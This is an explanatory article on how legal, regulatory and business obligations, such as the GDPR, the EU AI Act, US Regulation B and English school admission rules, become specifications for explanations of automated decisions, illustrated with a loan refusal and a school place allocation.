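# Explanation requirements: how legal, regulatory and business obligations become a specification of what an explanation must contain

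## What an explanation requirement is

An explanation requirement sets out what an organisation must explain about a decision, to whom and when. It can come from law, official guidance or the organisation's own policy. Banks face such requirements when they refuse a loan, and school authorities when they refuse a child a place. Lawmakers usually impose the duty in general terms, so lawyers, compliance staff and managers have to turn a phrase such as "meaningful information" into a specification that an engineer can build to and a colleague can check against.

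A refused loan shows why specifying an explanation takes work. *A taxonomy of explanations to support Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Alex, a fictional applicant for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software combines the details Alex enters with a credit score from a credit reference agency, a company that compiles people's borrowing records. Alex scores 715, below the bank's threshold of 750, and the bank refuses the loan. When Alex asks why, the bank could reply that the score was too low, provide the weights used to calculate the score from Alex's data, or write that the agency's report shows three late payments and identify them.

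All of these answers may be true, but some are much more useful to Alex than others. "Your score was too low" gives Alex nothing to check. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) lending rules, lenders must say more than that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A CFPB sample refusal letter tells the applicant that they scored too few points, but it also lists reasons, such as insufficient credit experience and the number of recent credit inquiries.

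The model's weights are exact, but they are almost useless to someone who cannot do the arithmetic. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating a complex formula is not an explanation. The letter about late payments reveals much less of the model, but Alex can look up the payments and dispute them. In the worked example, Alex brings new evidence about two of the three payments, and the bank offers an adjusted amount.

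Tsakalakis and colleagues use two of these answers to illustrate confidentiality. A bank may disclose that it refused a loan because of a low score, but the weights are for internal use only. An answer that the bank may disclose is not necessarily sufficient. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information, in a usable form, to meet the requirement it answers.

### Decisions, explanations and the people involved

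A decision system is software, with or without a machine-learning model, whose output decides or helps decide something about a person or organisation. One example is the bank's lending software. Another is the software a local education authority uses to match parents' preferences to each school's admission criteria, a task that involves applying rules more than making predictions.

Engineers and lawyers define a "decision" differently. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) defines it as any output of a data processing pipeline that has considered at least one data point. Lawyers often look at the effect on a person as well. Recent draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, broadly defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration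 or analysis", where it may influence later actions or engage a person's rights (quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May in *New ICO guidance on ADM*). Under the engineers' definition, Alex's score is a decision even before the bank compares it with a threshold. The engineers' broad definition is convenient for design because an engineer can attach an explanation to each intermediate output and leave the lawyer to work out which outputs the law covers.

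An explanation is a statement of details or reasons behind a decision that helps its recipient understand the decision and, where needed, act on it. The recipient is often the person the decision is about (the affected person, or "data subject" in data protection law), but may also be a regulator, an auditor or a member of the bank's staff. Alex needs to know how to ask for a review of the decision to refuse him or her credit, while the credit officer who carries out that review needs the threshold and the source of each payment record.

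An explanation requirement exists before any particular decision is made. "Tell refused applicants why" is a requirement, and the letter to Alex is one of perhaps thousands of explanations written to meet it. A domain expert, who knows the rules or the business well enough to judge what must be explained, works out what such a letter has to contain. Huynh and colleagues allow for managers, lawyers, policymakers or sociologists in this role, depending on where the duty comes from. Some organisations may give the role to a legal engineer, a domain expert who works between the compliance and engineering teams.

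### Where the requirements come from

Tsakalakis and colleagues classify the sources of explanation requirements as primary, secondary or tertiary. Primary sources are legislation and case law. Secondary sources are authoritative guidance and standards, which help organisations interpret the law and typically go beyond what it requires. Tertiary sources are an organisation's own policies and needs.

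A primary source can explicitly require an explanation. In England, under the *School Admission Appeals Code* (2022), which has the force of law, the letter telling a parent that a school place has been refused "must include the reason why admission was refused". An authority that leaves out the reason breaks this rule even if its decision was sound.

Other duties are implicit. The law demands something else, and an explanation is a good way to provide it. Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles. The article does not require the organisation to explain individual decisions. But a bank that generates an explanation of each decision for its own staff can use it to detect processing that departed from internal policy and keep it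 as evidence, though the bank could also rely on other audits.

When a duty is explicit, the legal source determines the minimum content, which is the information an explanation must include to satisfy the requirement. Business needs and good practice determine the minimum content for an implicit duty, so the domain expert has to decide what information would be useful as well as interpret a text.

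Whether a requirement is explicit or implicit can change. When Tsakalakis and colleagues classified the requirements that follow from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions with significant effects, they marked the duty to explain the decision reached as implicit. Scholars were then arguing over whether any right to an explanation existed, partly because the phrase appears in a recital, an introductory passage that is not itself binding. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the regulation contains "a genuine right to an explanation". A lawyer classifying the same requirements for an EU bank today would have good grounds to mark the duty as explicit.

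The standard British example of a secondary source is the guidance that the ICO wrote with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as practical guidance on good practice, not a statutory code. Such guidance adds detail to the law's general requirements. For instance, ICO guidance leads from a primary requirement to give meaningful information about the logic of a decision to two narrower ones: to name the types of information the system uses, and to explain why each is relevant.

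Secondary sources also go out of date. The web page for *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the full guidance from the same two bodies, has a notice that it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That act replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. On 31 March, the ICO published a new draft of its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). An organisation that listed its requirements in 2022 therefore has to review them.

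In-house rules are a tertiary source of explanation requirements. A bank may, for example, require every refusal to follow a set email template and pass a quality check before it goes out. Such rules can be more detailed than law or guidance. Organisations often write them to make compliance routine, but may also want to give better service than the law requires.

### Feature attribution and contrastive explanation

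Computer scientists have developed many ways to explain a model's output. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, lists feature importance, counterfactuals, representative examples, symbolic rules, simplified copies of the model and visual displays. Feature importance and counterfactuals matter most for explanation requirements because they come closest to answering "what counted against me?" and "what would have changed the result?"

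Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between the model's average output and its output for the case being explained among the inputs. In principle, it adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each by the average change it makes to the output. If the average applicant scores 760 and Alex scores 715, late payments might lower Alex's score by 60 points, while income raises it by 10 and length of credit history by 5. LIME, another common method, varies the inputs around the case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

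Lenders can do something similar with an ordinary points-based scorecard. The official commentary on the US rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes a method in which the lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The lender may take the average over all applicants, or only over those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The commentary accepts either baseline, though they can single out different factors for the same person, so even a numerical method leaves the lender some choice about which reasons to give.

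Attributions serve engineers better than applicants. Huynh and colleagues doubt that knowing which data point caused a model's recommendation will help a layperson understand how a decision was made or what to do about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a related point from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that even a correct attribution is not a meaningful explanation if its recipient can't act on it, for example by challenging the decision or having an error corrected. "Late payments: minus 60" is nearly useful to Alex, but it lacks the dates, the lender and the name of the agency that holds the record.

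A contrastive explanation, also called a counterfactual explanation, states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Software can find one by searching for a small change to the inputs that moves the output across the decision threshold. For Alex, it might find that the bank would have agreed to lend if there had been one late payment on file instead of three. This tells the applicant what mattered without revealing the bank's weights. The Court of Justice of the European Union has indicated that, in a credit-profiling case, telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result may be transparent enough.

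Choosing the contrast is difficult. A higher income, a smaller loan or a cleaner record might each have reversed the refusal, and a search for the smallest change may not find the one that Alex can use. Tsakalakis and colleagues use the technique before the decision, with sliders that let a prospective borrower vary income and other figures and see a projected loan. They see limited value in it for challenging a refusal, since few people can change their income at will. That objection is fair for income, but it is weaker when the deciding input may be wrong, as a record of a late payment may be.

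An explanation has to be true of the system that made the decision, whichever method an organisation chooses. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) lists compliance among the uses where people demand the true reason for a decision, and advises extreme caution with AI techniques that do not readily provide it. LIME's simple model only approximates the real one, so a lender should check how closely the two agree before giving LIME's result as a reason.

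### The model is one part of the decision

Even a perfect account of the model would omit much of what happened to Alex. Before the bank could use a score, someone had to match Alex to the right credit records, a step that involves the electoral register in the worked example. The bank then applied its own rules, including the threshold and a commitment to responsible lending. If the result had fallen between the bank's thresholds for automatic refusal and automatic approval, a credit officer would have decided. If one of the late payments belonged to a stranger with a similar name, a feature attribution would correctly show that late payments lowered the score, but it would not reveal the error because it does not cover how records are matched.

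Under the CFPB commentary on US lending rules, a lender that refuses an application because of its score must draw the reasons from the scored factors. If the application passes the scoring stage and a member of staff then refuses it, the reasons must come from the factors that person reviewed, even if the scoring system also used them. If the score leads to neither approval nor refusal and a member of staff then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender therefore cannot write the refusal letter from the model's output alone. It needs provenance, a structured record of the data, people, organisations and steps that led to the decision.

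The ICO and Turing guidance makes a comparable division. In the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, process-based explanations cover how a system is governed across its design and use, and outcome-based explanations cover what happened in a particular case. Tsakalakis and colleagues go further and deliberately build explanations from the records around the model, without examining its internals. This is reasonable for a letter to an applicant whose complaint concerns a payment record, but it would not reveal a bias inside the model. To detect such bias, they suggest adding techniques such as SHAP or LIME.

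### From obligation to tested explanation

Domain experts usually start by collecting the obligations that apply to a decision. They then list the explanation requirements that follow from those obligations and specify what each explanation must contain. Engineers check that the system can supply that content, and experts and recipients test the result. Much of the work comes early, because legislators write for lawyers, not engineers. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) points out that the GDPR alone has 99 articles, that one software project may fall under several regulations, and that the team must repeat the work whenever lawmakers amend a regulation.

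The fullest published account of the process is Explainability-by-Design, a method from the PLEAD project (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions) at the University of Southampton and King's College London. In its three phases, domain experts analyse the explanation requirements, data engineers build a service that generates the explanations, and the application's stakeholders validate them. Huynh and colleagues developed two test scenarios, a credit card application and the allocation of school places, with a credit agency and a local education authority. They simulated the decisions because the partners could not share real personal data.

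## What the laws ask for and what they leave open

Before writing a specification, a domain expert identifies what triggers each obligation, who must explain, to whom, by when, and which words define what the explanation must contain. Legislators usually settle most of these details precisely, but the wording on content tends to be the shortest part of the provision, and it needs the most interpretation.

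The table below covers the duties closest to Alex's loan and a child's school place, with a Canadian government rule for contrast. It uses several terms from the statutes. In data protection law, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A bank that buys scoring software is a deployer. Annex III lists uses of AI that the act treats as high-risk. Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending.

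| Duty | Trigger | Who explains to whom | When | Words on content | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller to data subject | On collecting the data, or normally within a month if the data come from elsewhere | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Applies |
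| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The same decisions, once the person asks | Controller to data subject | Within a month of the request; the controller can extend this by two months | The same words | Applies |
| UK GDPR Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Controller to data subject | No fixed deadline | Information about the decisions taken | Applies since 5 February 2026 |
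| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Lender to consumer | On request | "clear and comprehensible explanation" | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act Article 86 | An adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system | Deployer to affected person | On request, with no fixed deadline | "main elements of the decision taken" | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
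| AI Act Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | Provider to deployer | With the system | Information needed to interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Regulation B, § 1002.9 | Refusal of credit or other adverse action | Lender to applicant | Notice within 30 days of a completed application | Specific, principal reasons | Applies |
| School Admission Appeals Code (England) | Refusal of a school place | Admission authority to parent | In the refusal letter | "the reason why admission was refused" | Applies |
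| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Automated administrative decisions by federal bodies | Department to client | Depends on the impact level | "meaningful explanation" | Applies; revised since 2019 |

### The GDPR and the right to explanation

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require controllers to inform people about the automated decisions described in Article 22. The controller must tell people that it makes such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. It must provide this information unprompted under Articles 13 and 14, which it usually does in a privacy notice, and on request under Article 15.

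Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

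Despite the word "solely", Article 22 can apply when a lender buys a score from an agency and then decides for itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the ruling means that Article 22 covers the agency's score itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. The agency may then owe Alex an explanation too, so a domain expert has to establish which organisation took which decision before specifying what the explanation must contain.

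Scholars disputed for years whether these articles give people a right to have an individual decision explained. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017) that the binding text creates only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. They argued partly from timing, since a controller gives Article 13 information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats the same words, and "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. They added that the legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding article on automated decisions but left it in the recital.

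In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles argued that the information the law requires must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that people need it to exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also rejected a sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a full enough account of its logic, combined with a person's data, would show why that person got their result.

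How much a bank must disclose under the right of access depends on what the right is for. A page on the bank's website could be enough if the purpose is to tell people in outline how the bank uses automation, but not if it is to let Alex contest a refusal, because Alex cannot dispute late payments that the bank has never mentioned. National courts tended to favour general information. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose only aggregate weights, which apply across all cases, and an Austrian court that took a similar view.

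The Court of Justice largely settled the question for the EU in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h). But the argument about timing still holds for Articles 13 and 14, because a bank cannot explain a refusal before it happens. The same phrase therefore requires a general description for everyone whose data the bank collects and an account of the individual decision for an applicant who asks.

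Official guidance narrows the phrase somewhat. Górski quotes guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The guidelines list the categories of data used and why they are pertinent, how the controller builds any profile, why the profile is relevant, and how the controller uses it in a decision about the person. A bank could cover every item by telling Alex that it uses payment history because past lateness helps to predict default. Alex would still have to use the separate right to a copy of the personal data to find the three late payments. Under Recital 63, access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but a controller cannot withhold everything on that ground.

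These articles may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU digital laws. One amendment would rewrite Article 22 so that a controller could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Another would let controllers refuse access requests that abuse the right of access. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments after the AI part of the package became law in July 2026. The existing text applies until they adopt the amendments.

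### The UK version and its guidance

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's information articles when it left the EU. Under Articles 22A to 22D, which have since replaced Article 22, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Controllers may take such decisions more freely than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C requires controllers to give people information about decisions taken in relation to them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

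This duty concerns decisions the controller has already taken, so the timing argument from the EU dispute has little force against it. But Article 22C does not specify what the information must include, and *Dun & Bradstreet* does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. A UK bank therefore depends more on guidance than its EU competitors do.

The most detailed guidance is still *Explaining decisions made with AI*, from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. It divides explanations into six types:

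- **Rationale:** the reasons that led to the decision, in accessible language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed, manages and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** what data the organisation used in the decision, and how.
- **Fairness:** the steps it took to keep decisions unbiased.
- **Safety and performance:** how it ensured that the system is accurate, reliable and secure.
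- **Impact:** how it considered and monitors the system's effects on people and society.

The guidance lets an organisation give some of the six more prominence than others, depending on the sector, the decision's impact, the data, the urgency and the audience. For Alex, rationale, data and responsibility would come first, since they cover the reason for the refusal, the payment records used and where to send new evidence. An auditor might want fairness first.

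The six types are a useful starting list for a domain expert, but unlike the ICO's 2026 draft, they predate Article 22C. A bank that designs its explanations around them today should record which of its requirements come from the statute and which come only from the older guidance.

### Credit assessments under EU consumer law

Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 has a lower threshold than the GDPR. Article 18(8) applies whenever assessing a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. If a credit officer at Alex's bank weighed the score against other evidence and then refused the loan, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply, but the directive still would.

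Alex could then request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Alex could also express a view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the decision. Article 19 adds a more precise duty. A lender that refuses credit because of a search in a credit database must tell the consumer the result of the search, which database it consulted and what categories of data it took into account.

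The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but excludes mortgages. EU member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so practice has had almost no time to develop. Since a directive takes effect through national law, a bank that lends in several countries has to read each country's version.

Górski argues that the directive solves the GDPR's problem of scope but leaves the content of the explanation "anything but clear". Explaining the "logic" could mean stating only that the bank used AI, or describing where the system fits into the bank's procedure. It could also mean giving the input data, the effect of each input in general or on this applicant's result, the name of the algorithm or the full formulas. Some of these may be impossible to produce faithfully for a complex model.

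Górski proposes that the bank should justify its decision by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the outcome. Górski compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness and cannot simply write that the expert has decided the matter. Article 18(8) gives the proposal some support, since it mentions significance and effects as well as logic and links the explanation to a review. The proposal also suits Alex, who has more use for a reasoned letter than for a table of weights.

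Under Górski's proposal, though, a bank could write a respectable justification that has little to do with why its model produced the score. A specification based on the proposal would also need to require that every fact in the letter contributed to the score.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give the explanation even if a member of its staff made the decision.

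"Main elements of the decision" covers more than the model. In Alex's case it would plausibly include the bank's threshold and anything a credit officer added. The phrase leaves open how many elements the bank must give, whether they must be specific to Alex, and whether "late payments" counts as one element or each late payment counts separately.

Annex III covers both examples used here. It lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that determine admission or assign people to schools. A program that assigns school places may still fall outside the act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so an EU school authority whose program ranks children by siblings and distance could argue that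 it does not use AI.

Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes its requirements. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must, where applicable, describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output and give deployers the information they need to interpret that output. Günther and colleagues point out that a deployer could use this material in the explanation it owes under Article 86. A bank that buys a scoring system should therefore use the purchase contract to require the information it needs for Article 86 explanations, because it may have no other way to find out how a score was produced.

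*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the requirements for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The act's general date of application did not change. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system, so the date for each article needs a separate check.

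The amended Article 113 clearly postpones Article 13 for Annex III systems, since it postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III and Article 13 is in Section 2. Article 86 is in a later chapter, among the remedies. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the wording of Article 86 is unchanged, and no exception in Article 113 mentions it. On that basis, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

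Two other provisions make it doubtful that Alex could rely on it yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is high-risk until December 2027. Alex could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that the legislators chose particular sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. The reasons for the delay help Alex a little. Recital 40 of the amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities, and a bank has little need for a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

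Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the Chapter III date in December 2027, the regulation applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every scoring system that a bank uses in December 2026 falls into this group. On a literal reading, Article 86 is therefore in force but gives applicants almost nothing to enforce until those systems change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

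Górski also objects that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring at all, because Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it, and the Consumer Credit Directive does. This is persuasive for an ordinary consumer loan, but less so for a mortgage, which the directive excludes. If a credit officer took the decision without relying strongly on the score, the GDPR might not provide an explanation either, and Article 86 could fill the gap. The words "only to the extent" in Article 86(3) fit this reading, because they displace the right only as far as another law provides it.

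Which borderline systems count as high-risk is also still unsettled. In August 2026, Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advised providers and deployers to keep preparing despite the delay and to study the Commission's draft guidance on classification.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to any adverse action on credit, whether a neural network or a branch manager made the decision, so the European argument about "solely automated" decisions does not arise for American lenders. The lender's notice to the applicant must either state the reasons or explain the right to request them. If it only mentions the right, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

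Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the adverse action. Citing only the lender's internal standards or policies is not enough. The official commentary adds that the lender must disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

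Under the commentary, the lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A letter to Alex could use a phrase from the official sample form, "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", and comply with the rule without identifying any payment. Under another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency and tell the applicant of the right to a free copy and to dispute errors. Alex would have to use the letter and the report together to find the payment records.

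The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to the rules on liability for neutral practices that have a discriminatory effect, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It lists no change to the notice of reasons. But the amendments limit what an applicant can do with the notice, because under the amended rule the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise a claim based only on a factor's unequal effects. An applicant can still use the stated reasons to correct an error or show deliberate discrimination, but they are less useful for challenging a scoring factor that disadvantages one group more than others.

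Goodwin reports that the federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, a secondary source of explanation requirements, in the same month. The new text is based on principles and is less prescriptive than the old guidance, some of which dated from 2011. Banks that took their requirements for internal model explanations from the old guidance now have more discretion and fewer details to copy.

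### School places and Canadian government decisions

The English duty on school places specifies exactly when a refusal must be explained and to whom, but leaves open the main content, which is the reason for the refusal. The refusal letter must also mention the right of appeal, the deadline and the contact details for an appeal. A computer could check these three items, but the reason is harder to check. "The school was full" gives a reason without letting a parent tell whether the authority treated the child correctly.

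A more useful letter would help a parent prepare for an appeal, where a panel considers whether the admission arrangements were lawful and whether the authority applied them correctly to the child. It would name the criterion under which the authority ranked the child, the distance it measured, and the distance at which places ran out. The Appeals Code does not explicitly require these details in the authority's refusal letter. It is stricter about the panel's own decision letter, which must summarise the relevant factors and give clear reasons, including how and why the panel decided issues of fact or law.

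Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments have a stronger duty to explain decisions made with systems that could affect people more seriously. A department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels. The levels range from I, where the effects on people are slight, brief and reversible, to IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. In the version that took effect in 2019, a department with a Level I system only had to explain common results, for example in a list of frequently asked questions on its website. At Level II it had to explain a refusal if the person asked. At Levels III and IV it had to send an explanation with every refusal.

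The scale is attractive because individual explanations cost money and many automated decisions matter little. But it adjusted who received an explanation and when, while the phrase "meaningful explanation" stayed the same at every level. The phrase was left open until the Canadian government added a list of contents a few years later. The list includes the system's role, the criteria it applied and the principal factors behind the decision.

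### Open standards and closer rules

An open standard states a goal and leaves the organisation, and perhaps later a court, to decide what meets it. Examples are "meaningful information" in the GDPR, "clear and comprehensible explanation" in the credit directive and "main elements of the decision" in the AI Act. A closer rule fixes more of the content in advance. Regulation B is the best example, and Article 19 of the credit directive is another, since it is clear whether a lender has named the database. The school refusal letter combines closer rules about the appeal with an open duty to give the reason. Canada's directive has become more like a closer rule over time.

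Under an open standard, the domain expert has to decide what kinds of information to include, how much detail to give and how far to adapt the text to the reader. Some of these decisions are easy to overlook. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her that she would need $14,000 to get the loan. She plans to save for two years and apply again, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving more than $14,000 could not hurt her application. With a complex model, either assumption may be false, although the bank's statement was correct when it was made. Günther and colleagues would attach a card stating the limits within which the advice holds. The standard "clear and meaningful" does not specify whether the bank must give her such a warning, so the expert has to decide.

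More detailed rules leave less to decide. A US lender's compliance officer still decides which factors count as principal, how specific the wording should be, and whether to tell the applicant more than the rule requires. Compliance is also easier to test. A program can check that a letter contains between one and four reasons and that each matches a scored factor, but it can't simply look up whether the letter is meaningful. However, a lender can pass every such check with a letter that leaves Alex to guess which payments were late. An open standard at least gives Alex grounds to argue that the letter was not enough.

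A bank that lends in both the US and Europe could write one letter for both regimes. It would give the principal reasons as specifically as Regulation B requires, then the records behind them, the role software played and how to obtain a review. The timing would still differ, because the US notice is due within 30 days, while a European applicant may ask for an explanation months after the refusal. The bank may have replaced the model by then, so it has to keep a record of how it reached each decision.

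## How domain experts turn legal text into a list of requirements

A bank that writes one letter to comply with several legal regimes first needs to know every requirement the letter has to meet. In Explainability-by-Design, the domain expert starts from a document describing the decision system, its users and its decisions. The expert then scopes the decisions, analyses the requirements and specifies each explanation. Scoping and analysis take roughly five steps and produce a list of separate explanation requirements.

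| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope the decisions | A description of the system and the routes a case can take through it | A list of decisions to explain, who takes each one and whom it affects |
| Find the rules | The list of decisions; legislation, case law, guidance and internal policy | The provisions that apply to each decision |
| Break up each rule | The text of each provision | Separate duties, each with a source, a recipient and a trigger |
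| Add guidance | The duties; official guidance and standards | Narrower requirements, each attached to the duty it clarifies |
| Merge duplicates | The requirements from all sources | A shorter list, with every entry linked to all its sources |

### From the decision to the list

The expert first identifies the decisions in scope, because the route a case takes affects which laws apply. If Alex's bank refuses a loan automatically, Article 22 of the GDPR covers the decision, but it may not cover a refusal by a credit officer. Regulation B would cover both. The expert therefore lists each route as a separate decision, even if applicants see only one website and one kind of letter.

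For school places, Tsakalakis and colleagues invented a family in Southampton whose son gets a place at his parents' second-choice primary school. They treated Article 22 as out of scope as long as the council does not fully automate the allocation. That left the School Admissions Code, which accompanies the Appeals Code, and the general data protection duties to tell people how their data is used.

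The expert then divides each provision into duties. Paragraph 2.32 of the Admissions Code repeats the Appeals Code's rule that a refusal letter must give the reason and the appeal details. The authority must also tell parents to set out their grounds for appeal in writing, and it must not limit those grounds. Tsakalakis and colleagues turned the paragraph into two requirements, one for the reason and one for the information about appeals. Two requirements are enough for planning the letter, but someone checking it would want at least five, because a letter could give the deadline and omit the address. The ban on limiting the grounds rules out some wording but adds no text to the letter.

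The same team found five duties in Article 22 and Recital 71. An organisation must inform people about the automated decision-making, explain the decision, let them express a view, provide human intervention and advise them on how to challenge the decision. Human intervention depends more on staff than on written text. But people can only ask for it if they know it exists and whom to contact, so this duty also leads to an explanation requirement.

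Duties taken straight from legislation are often too vague to implement. The team's classification defines the minimum content for "meaningful information about the logic" as information meaningful enough to help people exercise their rights, which gives an engineer little more detail than the law does. Guidance supplies the detail. ICO guidance from 2018 covers the types of data and their relevance, the key decision points, the business rules that applied and any alternatives the organisation rejected. The expert records these as "children" of the legal duty they clarify. With the guidance added, the team's list for Article 22 grew to 19 requirements.

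An expert who works through several laws will also find near-duplicate requirements. For example, in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and the Consumer Credit Directive lets them ask for a review of a credit assessment. One paragraph in a refusal letter could tell applicants about both rights. To find duplicates, Tsakalakis and colleagues classify every requirement by features such as its trigger, recipient and content. Requirements with the same classification can share an explanation.

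Merging requirements needs care when their triggers differ. The directive applies even if a credit officer made the decision, so a bank that used the narrower trigger from Article 22 would leave the paragraph out of some letters that need it. A merged entry should also keep its links to both laws. Otherwise, when legislators amend one of them, someone may delete text that the other still requires.

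### The legal engineer

The PLEAD team does not think that organisations can fully automate this work, particularly when it starts from legislation. They warn that the detailed requirements an expert writes "can be opinionated" and do not necessarily cover everything the broader rule requires. In their example, an organisation might respond to the GDPR's accuracy requirement with a record showing that the data stayed intact throughout processing. But that record does not prove that the data are correct or that the processing is lawful, and people have a right of access so that they can check both.

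The role of legal engineer was introduced to interpret the legal text and keep track of what the interpretation leaves out. The legal engineer collects high-level requirements from the legal and compliance team, along with the organisation's position on disputed legal terms, and gives the engineers a preliminary list. The legal engineer then joins the engineering team and revises the list with them until they have a working prototype. In the pilots, the legal engineer and the data engineer had to keep talking while the data engineer designed the records, the queries and the text of the explanations, because a detailed list was not enough.

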